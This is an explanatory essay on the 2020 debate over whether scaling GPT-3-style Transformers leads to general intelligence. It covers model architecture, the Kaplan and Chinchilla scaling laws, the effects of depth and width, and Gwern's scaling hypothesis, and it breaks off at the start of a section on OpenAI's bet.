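# Whether Scaling Up Transformers Like GPT-3 Leads to General Intelligence: The 2020 Debate and the Evidence Since

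## GPT-3 and the question it raised

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it as a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and otherwise much the same design. Both were Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers invented in 2017 for machine translation. Yet GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic when given a few examples of the task, while GPT-2 mostly could not pick up tasks this way.

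Some observers concluded that scaling up this kind of Transformer further would eventually produce an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Others saw GPT-3 as just a bigger GPT-2. Understanding their disagreement requires a rough idea of what is inside the model.

### How a GPT model works

A GPT model processes text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word breaks into several. GPT-3 takes in up to 2,048 tokens at a time and calculates how likely each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

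GPT-3 turns each token into a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The vectors then pass through 96 layers, each of which changes them in two steps.

The first operation, attention, moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes three short vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one:

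$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{128})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{128})}$$

The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by $w_{ij}$. For example, in a passage about Marie Curie, a head could carry information from the name forward to a later "she". Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads that run in parallel, each on vectors of 128 numbers (96 × 128 = 12,288).

After attention, a feedforward network processes each position separately. It expands the vector to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. Attention and the feedforward network each add their output to the existing vector, so later layers build on what earlier ones computed. After all 96 layers, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

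Nearly all the parameters are in these layers. In a layer of width $d$, attention has about $4d^2$ parameters and the feedforward network has about $8d^2$, so a model with $n$ layers has roughly $12nd^2$. For GPT-3 this is 174 billion, and most of the remaining parameters are in the vectors for the vocabulary.

| | Largest GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
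| Width | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Heads per layer | 25, of 64 numbers each | 96, of 128 numbers each |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Text collected for training | about 10 billion tokens | 499 billion tokens |

GPT-3 has only twice as many layers as GPT-2, which doubles the parameter count, but its layers are also wider, which increases the count by a further factor of about 59. Brown and colleagues made one notable change to the architecture, alternating ordinary attention with a sparser kind that covers only nearby positions.

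Training consists of predicting text that people have already written. At each position the model assigns some probability to the token that really does come next, and the loss is the average penalty for not having given it more:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If the model gave a token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit, and if it gave 1 in 1,024, the loss is 10 bits. The training algorithm calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this with the next batch of text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from pages gathered through links, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues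 sampled more often from the sources they thought were better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text used as a standard test of prediction, the loss fell from about 5.2 bits per word for GPT-2 to 4.4 for GPT-3. This is equivalent to going from a choice among about 36 equally likely words to a choice among about 20. The improvement in word prediction was large, but it does not by itself explain why people began to talk about general intelligence.

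### Learning from the prompt

The reason was what Brown and colleagues called in-context learning. Until then, engineers usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it. They took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of that task. Each new task required a new dataset. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, the researchers put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

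The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) gave an example in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The prompt contains questions about the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, each followed by its answer (Paris, Madrid, Vilnius), and ends with a question about the capital of Brazil. The most likely continuation is then the name of a city, possibly the correct one. The examples don't change the model's parameters. They affect only the vectors that pass through the layers while the model processes that prompt, so they have no effect on the next one. A prompt with several examples is called "few-shot" (10 to 100 would usually fit in GPT-3's input), one with a single example "one-shot", and one with only an instruction "zero-shot".

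Brown and colleagues made few-shot learning their main result, and put it in their title, because it might remove the need for task-specific data. People can usually do a new language task after a sentence of instruction or an example or two. A single model that could do the same could be used for any task that can be expressed as text. They also had reason to expect size to help. Earlier work had shown that loss fell smoothly as models grew, and in-context learning might improve too because it draws on skills stored in the parameters. They tested this by training eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

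Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples. The clearest example is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several worked examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10 points, to 86.4%. The previous record was 68%.

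GPT-3's results on other benchmarks were more mixed. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt scored 29.9%, while a far smaller fine-tuned model scored 36.6%. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A software bug had left some test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much, but Brown and colleagues found that the overlap made little difference on most benchmarks. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in the prompt or only recognises one from its training, a question that would divide their readers.

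### The reactions of 2020

The paper followed another from OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in January 2020. *Scaling Laws* gave fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. GPT-3 extended the test to a hundred times more computing power, and its loss was close to what the formulas predicted. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3: What's it good for?*, cites an estimate that the computing alone cost $4.6 million.

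GPT-3 drew little interest from researchers at first, as the independent writer Gwern Branwen remarked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. They had not faded, and Gwern argued that much larger models were affordable and likely to be far more capable. In the same weeks nostalgebraist, who had used and written about GPT-2 with enthusiasm, dismissed GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2" and its paper as an exercise in benchmark scores. Later nostalgebraist retracted some of this, including the remark that a less interesting Transformer paper was hard to imagine, but still objected that the few-shot results were confusing and numerically weak.

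On 10 June the blogger Scott Alexander tried to assess GPT-3 in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*. On AI he trusted both Gwern, who had got GPT-2 to write poetry and play some chess, and nostalgebraist, who ran a blog that GPT-2 wrote. Both had read the GPT-3 paper, and they disagreed "pretty strongly" about what it meant. Alexander did not feel able to judge who was right, and warned readers that the post would be somewhat incoherent as a result. Everyone agreed, though, that GPT-3 was a larger version of the old design, and OpenAI's researchers had been open about it.

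The next day OpenAI (2020) opened a private test of the model, which outsiders could apply to join. As more of them got access in July, examples of GPT-3's writing spread on social media. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) quoted one developer who wrote, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future," but it judged the model to be no step towards true intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much". By 22 September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

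The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both professors at New York University, were not given access to GPT-3, so a colleague who had it ran their test questions. In August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported that the answers showed a poor grasp of everyday physics, biology and social life. Even so, when the AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University, asked experts for the most impressive AI advance of 2020, they most often named GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

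### Three claims in one

Much of the argument ran together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that loss will keep falling as models grow. Loss is a single measurable quantity, and GPT-3 was good evidence for this claim. Nostalgebraist readily accepted it.

Another claim is that new abilities will follow. The claim about loss does not imply this, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Arithmetic makes up a tiny share of what people write, so a model could improve its average a lot by learning more names and phrases and still be unable to add. It could also learn to add with hardly any visible change in the average. In the discussion beneath the essay, nostalgebraist pointed out that loss had fallen smoothly all the way to 175 billion parameters, while scores on some tasks climbed, others stayed flat, and arithmetic appeared only in the largest models. An opponent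 in the same thread thought the abilities that appeared late were the best evidence that something general was developing.

The boldest claim is that scaling up will produce general intelligence. This requires new abilities to keep appearing until no important part of human thinking is missing, and a person can expect many new abilities without expecting them to go that far. The paper moved one reader in the thread from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up, but only from about 20% to 30% confidence that some form of transformative AI was within five years. A commenter further down gave about a 10% chance that scaling up existing designs would be enough for AGI.

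### What would count as general intelligence

The participants in the debate also meant different things by general intelligence. Gwern judged it by the work a model could do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argues that if a model could predict the next character of any text as well as a person can, it could replace people in "any kind of text-writing job", and it would make no sense to deny that it understood.

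Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI and the brain, set a narrower requirement in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). A system would have to grasp a new concept from one good explanation, keep it and build on it, and invent concepts that nobody has had before. Byrnes expressed "very low confidence" in the whole argument, and in 2023 added a notice that readers should not assume it still represented the author's views.

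Marcus and Davis took general intelligence to mean reasoning broadly, as people do, without being trained for every task. They thought this required understanding what words mean and how they relate to the world.

A model could satisfy one of these tests and fail another. One that drafted every routine letter and report in an office would meet much of Gwern's standard but provide almost no evidence of meeting Byrnes's, because that work needs no new ideas. Taken literally, though, "any kind" of writing includes original science, so a model that met Gwern's standard would also meet Byrnes's. Marcus and Davis disagreed with Gwern about what a right answer shows. When GPT-3 got a question wrong in one wording and right in another, they denied that the success showed any underlying understanding, because nobody could know beforehand which wording would work.

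These disagreements produced four positions. Gwern held that a simple design that scales well will develop general intelligence if given enough varied data and computing power, because predicting text well enough requires it. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to become more reliable at what smaller ones could already do, without becoming smart in any new way. A later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out this view at more length. Byrnes suspected that Transformers do the wrong kind of computation, and that general intelligence may need an algorithm that searches among models of the world for as long as a problem requires. Marcus and Davis held that a system that learns only how words go together does not come to understand the world, however much text it is trained on.

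## What the 2020 scaling laws say about size, width, depth and heads

The least disputed part of the argument was how well a larger model would predict text, because OpenAI had measured the trend before it announced GPT-3. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the upper end matching the largest GPT-2. They used WebText2, a collection of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least a few upvotes. The full collection had about 23 billion tokens, and the smallest sample they trained on had 22 million. Their parameter counts left out the vectors for the vocabulary and for positions in the text, which later turned out to have distorted one of their main conclusions.

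### The three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues found three formulas that predict the loss, one each for the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the amount of computing $C$:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. Each formula holds only while the other two quantities are not the bottleneck, and the compute formula also assumes that the model is the best size for the budget.

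The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} = 0.95$, a cut of about 5%. A 117-fold increase, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, multiplies it by 0.70, a cut of about 30% if nothing else limits the model. Halving the loss by increasing size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, and halving it by increasing computing would take a million times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when exponents are small, large multiples of computing produce modest reductions in loss. The regularity of the results impressed people. On logarithmic axes, they lay close to a straight line across six orders of magnitude or more, with no sign of bending at the upper end.

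The trend also held on Wikipedia and books, where the same models' loss was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, credit Henighan and colleagues with extending the law in 2020 to images, video, multimodal tasks and mathematics. The slope depends on the type of data, however. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on recorded speech and also found power laws, but the ones for language ability were much flatter. Their exponents imply that a gain in grammar that takes 10 times the computing for a text model takes about 1,400 times for a speech model.

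### The shape experiment

Kaplan and colleagues next asked whether the arrangement of a model's parameters matters. The number of parameters, $N$, is 12 × layers × width², so a few wide layers can have the same $N$ as many narrow ones. This let them fix $N$ and trade depth against width.

For models of about the same size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. After a correction for the small difference in size, a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 (1.3 billion parameters) came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600 (1.5 billion), the shape of the largest GPT-2. At the other extreme, one model had 207 layers of width 768.

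The number of heads was easier to test because it does not appear in the formula. The heads in a layer divide its width, so adding heads at a fixed width makes each one smaller without changing the parameter count. Adding heads this way barely changed the loss either. In terms of loss, then, giving a model "more width, depth and heads" amounted to giving it more parameters. Width raises the count fastest because the formula squares it, and extra heads raise it only if the width grows to fit them.

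The finding is about the shape of a Transformer, and the type of network still mattered. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more context to use.

To lower its loss by 3%, a model needs about one and a half times as many parameters, given an exponent of 0.076. That increase is small next to GPT-3's hundredfold growth, but it would matter to a company about to pay for a large training run.

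### Where shape does matter

Kaplan and colleagues noted that models with a single layer fell off the common line, as did models with extreme ratios of depth to width. To try to explain this, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, analysed a simplified Transformer without its nonlinear steps. They used separation rank to measure how well such a network can relate one half of its input to the other. The separation rank is the fewest terms needed to write the output as a sum of products, where one factor in each product depends only on the first half of the input and the other only on the second. At a rank of 1, the network cannot take into account whether the two halves fit together.

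They proved that the rank grows double-exponentially with depth, but only until the number of layers reaches about $\log_3(\text{width})$. Past that point, extra depth and extra width help about equally. Experiments on ordinary Transformers, with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters, supported the general form of this result, because each size had a best depth that grew with the logarithm of the width. But for GPT-3's width, the theorem puts the threshold at about 9 layers, while the curve fitted to the experiments puts it at about 79.

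Levine and colleagues extrapolated the fitted curve to GPT-3, which was nearly 300 times larger than any model they had trained. They estimated that the best shape for 175 billion parameters was 80 layers of width 13,500. By that estimate, GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288, was slightly too deep, and its smaller versions were too shallow. The 13-billion-parameter version, for example, had 40 layers instead of the estimated optimum of 60.

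A more serious exception appears when models are measured by something other than loss. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 Transformers of up to 30 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on language tasks. Pretraining loss depended on size and hardly on shape, as in the 2020 result, but much of that pattern disappeared after fine-tuning. A model with 1.1 billion parameters and extra layers predicted text worse than a standard one with 2.9 billion, yet scored 79.3 against 78.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Depth had the largest effect and the number of heads one of the smallest, and the benefit of adding layers faded at around 32 to 36 layers. The numbers do not carry over directly to GPT-3, because these models had a different design and prompting a model with examples involves no fine-tuning, but they clearly show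 that a model with worse loss can do better on language tasks.

Recent studies disagree about whether it is better to make a model deeper or wider. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) compared two models of nearly 7 billion parameters and found that one with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a wider one with 32. The difference is about 5%, as much as one gains by doubling the parameters. However, they used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and the same random seed for every model, so the deeper networks may have needed different settings. In a much smaller comparison, *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) started from one 12-layer model and found that adding layers cut the loss more per parameter than adding width, though it warns against a general rule. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews a series of such studies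 and links their conclusions to the particular models and training recipes. Theory does not settle the question and, according to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), cannot even justify the common practice of increasing depth and width in a fixed proportion.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gives the best explanation so far of why shape matters so little. Liu and colleagues tracked how much each layer of a trained model changes the vector at a position. The first and last layers make large changes. Most of those in between make small changes of similar size, and these shrink as models get deeper. The team concluded that most layers in effect estimate the same quantity, so adding layers reduces the error by averaging their estimates. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2020.

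Liu and colleagues also refitted about 200 earlier training results with separate terms for width and depth. Each term shrank roughly in inverse proportion to its own dimension (with exponents of 0.98 and 1.2). This would explain both the rule and its exceptions. When neither term dominates, trading some depth for width changes the total little, but in a very shallow model the depth term is large and adding width doesn't reduce it. These results describe the average token, so they leave open whether a fixed number of layers limits what a model can do on the rare tokens that take many steps of reasoning.

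### The correction of 2022: data should grow with size

Loss also depends on how a developer divides a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with computing as $C^{0.73}$, and the amount of data as only $C^{0.27}$. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, and for two years the field built models accordingly. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on no more text than GPT-3.

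Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways. One was to follow models of fixed sizes through training and note which had the lowest loss at each level of computing. Another was to fix nine budgets and vary the model size within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

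$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which still cannot know exactly what a writer will put next. The other terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training data. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that model size and data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so doubling the model means doubling the data. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

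*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the fitted constants as $E = 1.693$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.339$ and $\beta = 0.285$. With these constants, the formula gives the following values, in nats, for models trained on DeepMind's text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Total loss |
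|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

For a model like GPT-3, the shortage of training data raises the loss more than three times as much as the limited size does. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.91, hardly better than Chinchilla's.

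Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Both models have 80 layers, and Chinchilla has half the width and half the heads. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. The comparison rests on only two large training runs, but the gap is wide and in the direction the formula predicted. By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as GPT-3 was, which raised the question of where so much text would come from.

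Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference between their answer and that of Kaplan and colleagues on the 2020 schedule for lowering the learning rate. The schedule was the same length in every run, so a loss read off partway through was worse than a shorter run would have achieved, and training on less data looked less effective than it was. They also pointed out that most of the 2020 models were very small. Pearce and Song found a better explanation in the vocabulary parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count. Leaving them out had brought models of different depths onto a single line, but it also skewed the advice about data. The vocabulary takes up a large share of a tiny model, so the count without it grows faster than the true size. Pearce and Song trained five small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they omitted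 the vocabulary. The schedule made much less difference.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter stays about the same at every scale only because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that better text lowers the ratio. The ratio also leaves out the cost of using a model after training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers have since trained small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

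So the claim that loss falls with scale survived 2022, but "scale" could no longer mean parameters alone.

### Why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. They had no theory to explain the formulas, and said this made it hard to know when to trust them.

Most explanations since then attribute the scaling law to the training text. Word frequencies also follow a power law, Zipf's law: a few words are very common and a great many are rare. The patterns a model has to learn may be distributed the same way. If it learns the common ones first and then increasingly rare ones, each further step lowers the average loss by less, and a power law results. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes this as the popular view, but doubts how well some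 of the simplified models behind it represent language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from Zipf's law using Heaps' law, which concerns how fast new words appear in a growing text, and Hilberg's hypothesis, which concerns how much new information a longer passage adds.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) tests an account of this kind numerically. It measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. It then predicts the exponent for data from these two measurements alone, with no free parameters. The prediction closely matched the results of training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on simple stories and on Wikipedia text.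 The theory covers only the case where data is the limit, but it is the first to derive such an exponent from the language itself.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't require a power law in the data. It traces the regularity to the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights or probabilities that add up to one. As the softmax's output concentrates on fewer options, the signal that drives further learning shrinks. In toy models, this alone made the loss fall as a power law with an exponent of one third. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for data, 0.285, is not far from that, so a close match with this one number isn't enough to choose between the theories. If the exponent comes from the language, developers can change it only by changing the text, but if it comes from the softmax, a different architecture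 might learn faster.

### What the laws leave open

Where the loss curve flattens is an open question. The 2020 formulas have no floor, but the loss on real text can never reach zero, so Kaplan and colleagues knew the formulas had to fail somewhere, and their own equations showed roughly where. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from computing eventually drops below the lowest loss that so little data allows. The two curves cross at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten in the first two. They conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text. A few months later, GPT-3 used about a third of that computing. If data grows faster, the contradiction disappears, and so does the reason to expect a limit at that point.

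Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has an explicit floor, but it was estimated by extending a curve, and nobody has measured it directly. When the research group Epoch AI refitted the same results in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. Chinchilla was 0.23 nats above the floor on the first estimate and 0.16 on the second, so the change in fitting procedure cut the estimated room for improvement by about a third.

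Yan and colleagues go further and argue that the law for loss breaks down in very large models, where loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts. They split the loss into three parts. Only one part, which depends on how high the model ranks the correct token, falls as a power law, and it makes up less of the total as models grow. The idea is plausible, but the evidence from their 32 models is weak. On Wikipedia text, for instance, a power law explained 86% of the variation in the ranking part and 84% in the whole loss. Fitting a straight line to a curve that has a floor would also produce an apparent slowdown.

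The laws also don't predict which abilities come at which loss. Kaplan and colleagues argued that even a small decrease in loss could bring a large improvement in quality when a model is near the floor. Adding a string of random tokens to every passage would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any of them worse at language, so the distance from the floor is a more meaningful measure than the total loss. They added that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as steady growth in an economy gives no indication of the inventions behind it, and left this for others to investigate. A model with lower loss can still be worse at some tasks. Chinchilla, which came soon after, predicted every kind of text in a standard collection better than Gopher did, but did worse at college mathematics and formal logic.

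## The case that scale is enough

The scaling laws do not predict abilities, but Gwern Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model must gain new abilities if its loss gets low enough. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and what other people want, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must take these into account. Gwern calls this the pretraining thesis and explains it by following an imaginary model through training.

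### From letters to reasoning

The model predicts one character at a time, so its loss is measured in bits per character. Before training, it gives all 256 possible values of a byte the same probability, so its loss is 8 bits per character. The table shows what happens as it trains. Gwern based the figures loosely on experience training small networks and offers them only as an illustration.

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
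|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter and the space are | about 5 |
| Which words exist, plurals, punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and style; a few sentences could pass as human | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance | about 0.7 |

The model moves on to each stage because the easy gains from the previous one run out. Once it can spell, it can improve little at predicting letters within words, and the hard part is predicting which word comes next. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" becomes more likely, so the model predicts better if it gives some probability to a "W". But associating the two names isn't enough to predict sentences about which man was president first. For that, the model has to learn how the word "after" works.

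From here on, the gains in prediction are tiny. One of Gwern's examples is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses one bit on that word. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Errors that span many sentences, such as treating a dead character as alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

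Gwern estimated that models were still more than 0.4 bits worse than people, and argued that this gap contained most of what we call thinking. Closing it would require abilities such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, building an essay towards its conclusion, and keeping track of a dozen dinner guests all scheming against one another. Gwern compares this to differences in ability between people. Almost everyone can pick up a cup of tea, but people differ in how they handle a few rare, difficult decisions, one of which can ruin a life. A small average improvement could matter a great deal if it comes from handling those decisions better.

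Leo Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020) made much the same argument and added a way to estimate how small the remaining gap in loss might be. Suppose a user has to generate $N$ samples, each $L$ tokens long, to get a good one. Making good samples $N$ times more likely takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the model needs to improve by only about $\log_2(N)/L$ bits per token. Gwern had found that roughly one GPT-3 sample in five was good. For 500-token samples, the gap would be less than 0.005 bits per token.

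The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but it does not show that training will produce one, because a model can also keep lowering its loss by learning more facts. Leo Gao thought the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would understand the world better. Gao also thought the loss would probably get close to its lowest possible value, but that nobody knew how close it needed to get.

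Gao also answered the objection that a text predictor has no goals or memory. A separate program could prompt the model to list possible actions and predict their results, then search through sequences of actions for the best one. The model could then break the chosen action into smaller steps and translate them into computer commands, with written summaries serving as its memory. Gao thought that GPT-3 did not predict the world well enough for this to work, but that a larger model might.

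### Why a large network might learn rules instead of memorising

To explain why a network would learn to reason when it could memorise, Gwern pictures a large network as many smaller ones, each with its own way of predicting the text. Those that memorise passages or rely on superficial cues learn fastest, and a network that is small or trained only briefly ends up with nothing else. With more varied text and longer training, they fall behind the ones that have found a general rule.

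Arithmetic is the main example. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. A table is good enough for adding two numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000 such sums. But there are a million sums for numbers below 1,000, and 10 billion for numbers below 100,000. A model that keeps being trained on new sums will eventually do better with the procedure, and might switch to it quite suddenly. Gwern explains in-context learning the same way. Internet text contains so many small, slightly different tasks that the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn how to work out a task from its context.

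There was some evidence for this. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, compared the models' loss on their training pages with their loss on pages held back from training. The two losses were similar, and both fell as the models grew. A model that had mostly memorised its training pages would have had a much lower loss on those pages. Gwern also cites game-playing programs that, when trained on a few hundred levels of a game, learned each level separately and got worse at others. Programs trained on thousands of levels began to handle levels they had never seen.

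None of this shows that GPT-3 had learned a procedure for addition, and Gwern did not look inside the network for one. Similar loss on new pages rules out copying whole passages, but GPT-3 could still have relied on phrases and patterns that recur across pages. Gwern noticed that GPT-3 did five-digit addition much better when the numbers contained commas, because the commas changed how the digits were grouped into tokens. The published scores therefore understated what GPT-3 could do, but the result also suggests that its method was fragile.

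### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Gwern distinguishes two views of what AI still lacks. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find one design, such as a network built from attention, that they can apply fairly uniformly and keep making larger. Intelligent behaviour will develop because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks in the data. In this view, the human brain is a parallel because it looks like a scaled-up primate brain. According to the weak scaling hypothesis, general intelligence needs several algorithms, for things like long-term memory and exploration. Researchers have yet to find some of these, and each will need a lot of computing once they do.

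Both sides therefore expect more computing power to help. They disagree about whether computing power and data alone can produce general intelligence, or whether new ideas are also needed.

Even the strong hypothesis does not require GPT-3's exact design, only one that can be scaled up. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern calls GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete" and lists its faults, including the short input and the restriction to text. Gwern imagined successors that also learned from video and practised thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Gwern also thought that older networks that read text one token at a time would probably have worked, at greater expense.

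The idea had a well-known precedent in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power are the most effective in the end. He described the same sequence in several fields. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but progress then stalled until a simpler method with far more computing power overtook it. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built knowledge of words and sounds, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

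These cases are good evidence against designing intelligence by hand, but they support the strong hypothesis less clearly. In each case, someone had to find a method that suited the problem. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and GPT-3 uses only learning. He also wanted programs "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing could be either kind.

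### OpenAI's bet

Gwern used the two hypotheses to explain why OpenAI had built GPT-3 when two larger laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, had not. Both had access to Google's money and computers, and researchers at Google had invented the Transformer.

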